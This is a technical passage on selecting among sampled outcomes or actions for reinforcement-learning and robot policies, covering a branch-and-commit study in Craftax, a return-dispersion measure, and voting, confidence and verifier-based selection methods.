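With a simulator, one can choose among outcomes instead of actions. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, did this for reinforcement learning agents without changing their policies. At regular intervals, their procedure makes seven copies of the game and lets the policy play each for 20 steps. It then scores the results and continues the game from the end of the best copy.

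In Craftax, a survival game, this raised the average return from 32.09 to 36.21 (12.8%) when the copies' scores included the agent's value estimate. Keeping the copy with the most reward, without using the value estimate, gave 35.40, and keeping a random copy gave 32.00.

Most of this gain came from favorable random events in the game rather than better actions. With the stronger of two policies, all seven copies began with the same action at 84.9% of branching points. They still ended differently because of the random events, and the procedure kept the copy in which those events went well. When Admoni and colleagues gave all seven copies the same random events, the gain disappeared (the average return was 31.53), though this test had only 30 episodes per condition. Keeping only the best first action would have captured 10.6% of the gain within the 20 steps.

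A robot can't use this procedure because it can't return to an earlier moment and keep the luckiest outcome. A simulated score obtained this way also doesn't show that the policy has improved.

Admoni and colleagues measure the opportunity for such gains by the dispersion of returns. If R₁ to R_K are the returns of the K copies, then

Δ = max(R₁, …, R_K) − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

This is different from action spread, as two made-up states show:

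| | First actions | Returns | Variation ratio | Dispersion Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 right | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 0 | 6 |
| State 2 | 4 right, 3 left | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.43 | 0 |

In state 1, the policy consistently recommends one action, but the result depends on chance. In state 2, its recommendations are spread across equally good actions. A rule based on action spread would flag only state 2 as an opportunity to improve the result, although choosing among those actions makes no difference.

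The choice of action mattered more for the weaker policy. Its seven copies all began with the same action at only 15.1% of branching points, and differences between first actions accounted for 40.5% of the variance in returns, compared with 3.1% for the stronger policy. But five methods of deliberately making the actions more varied all gave lower returns than the policy's own samples, probably because many of the added actions were poor.

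### When the policy's own samples are enough

A vote amplifies whatever most samples get right or wrong, so it is most useful for a policy that usually chooses roughly the right action but makes small, scattered errors, such as closing the gripper slightly off centre. Selecting actions by confidence can also help such a policy, which is consistent with MG-Select's gains on pick-and-place tasks. If almost every sample is already good, choosing among them can improve performance only slightly.

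When the policy is usually wrong, choosing well requires information that its samples don't contain. HDH gets this information from past failures, and CoVer gets it from broader knowledge of images and language. The policy's confidence isn't enough, because the CoinRun policy that ran past the coin could be confident in samples that all led to the end of the level. A verifier can also miss this error if its training data never separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

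No selection method can help when every sample fails, as in 10 of the 48 kitchen states. MG-Select and the vote on predicted images only compare samples with one another, so they always select one, even when all of them are bad. HDH estimates each sample's chance of success, so a designer could make the robot abstain when both estimates are low. Hsieh and colleagues did not test this, and a designer would first need to check the estimates in unfamiliar situations.
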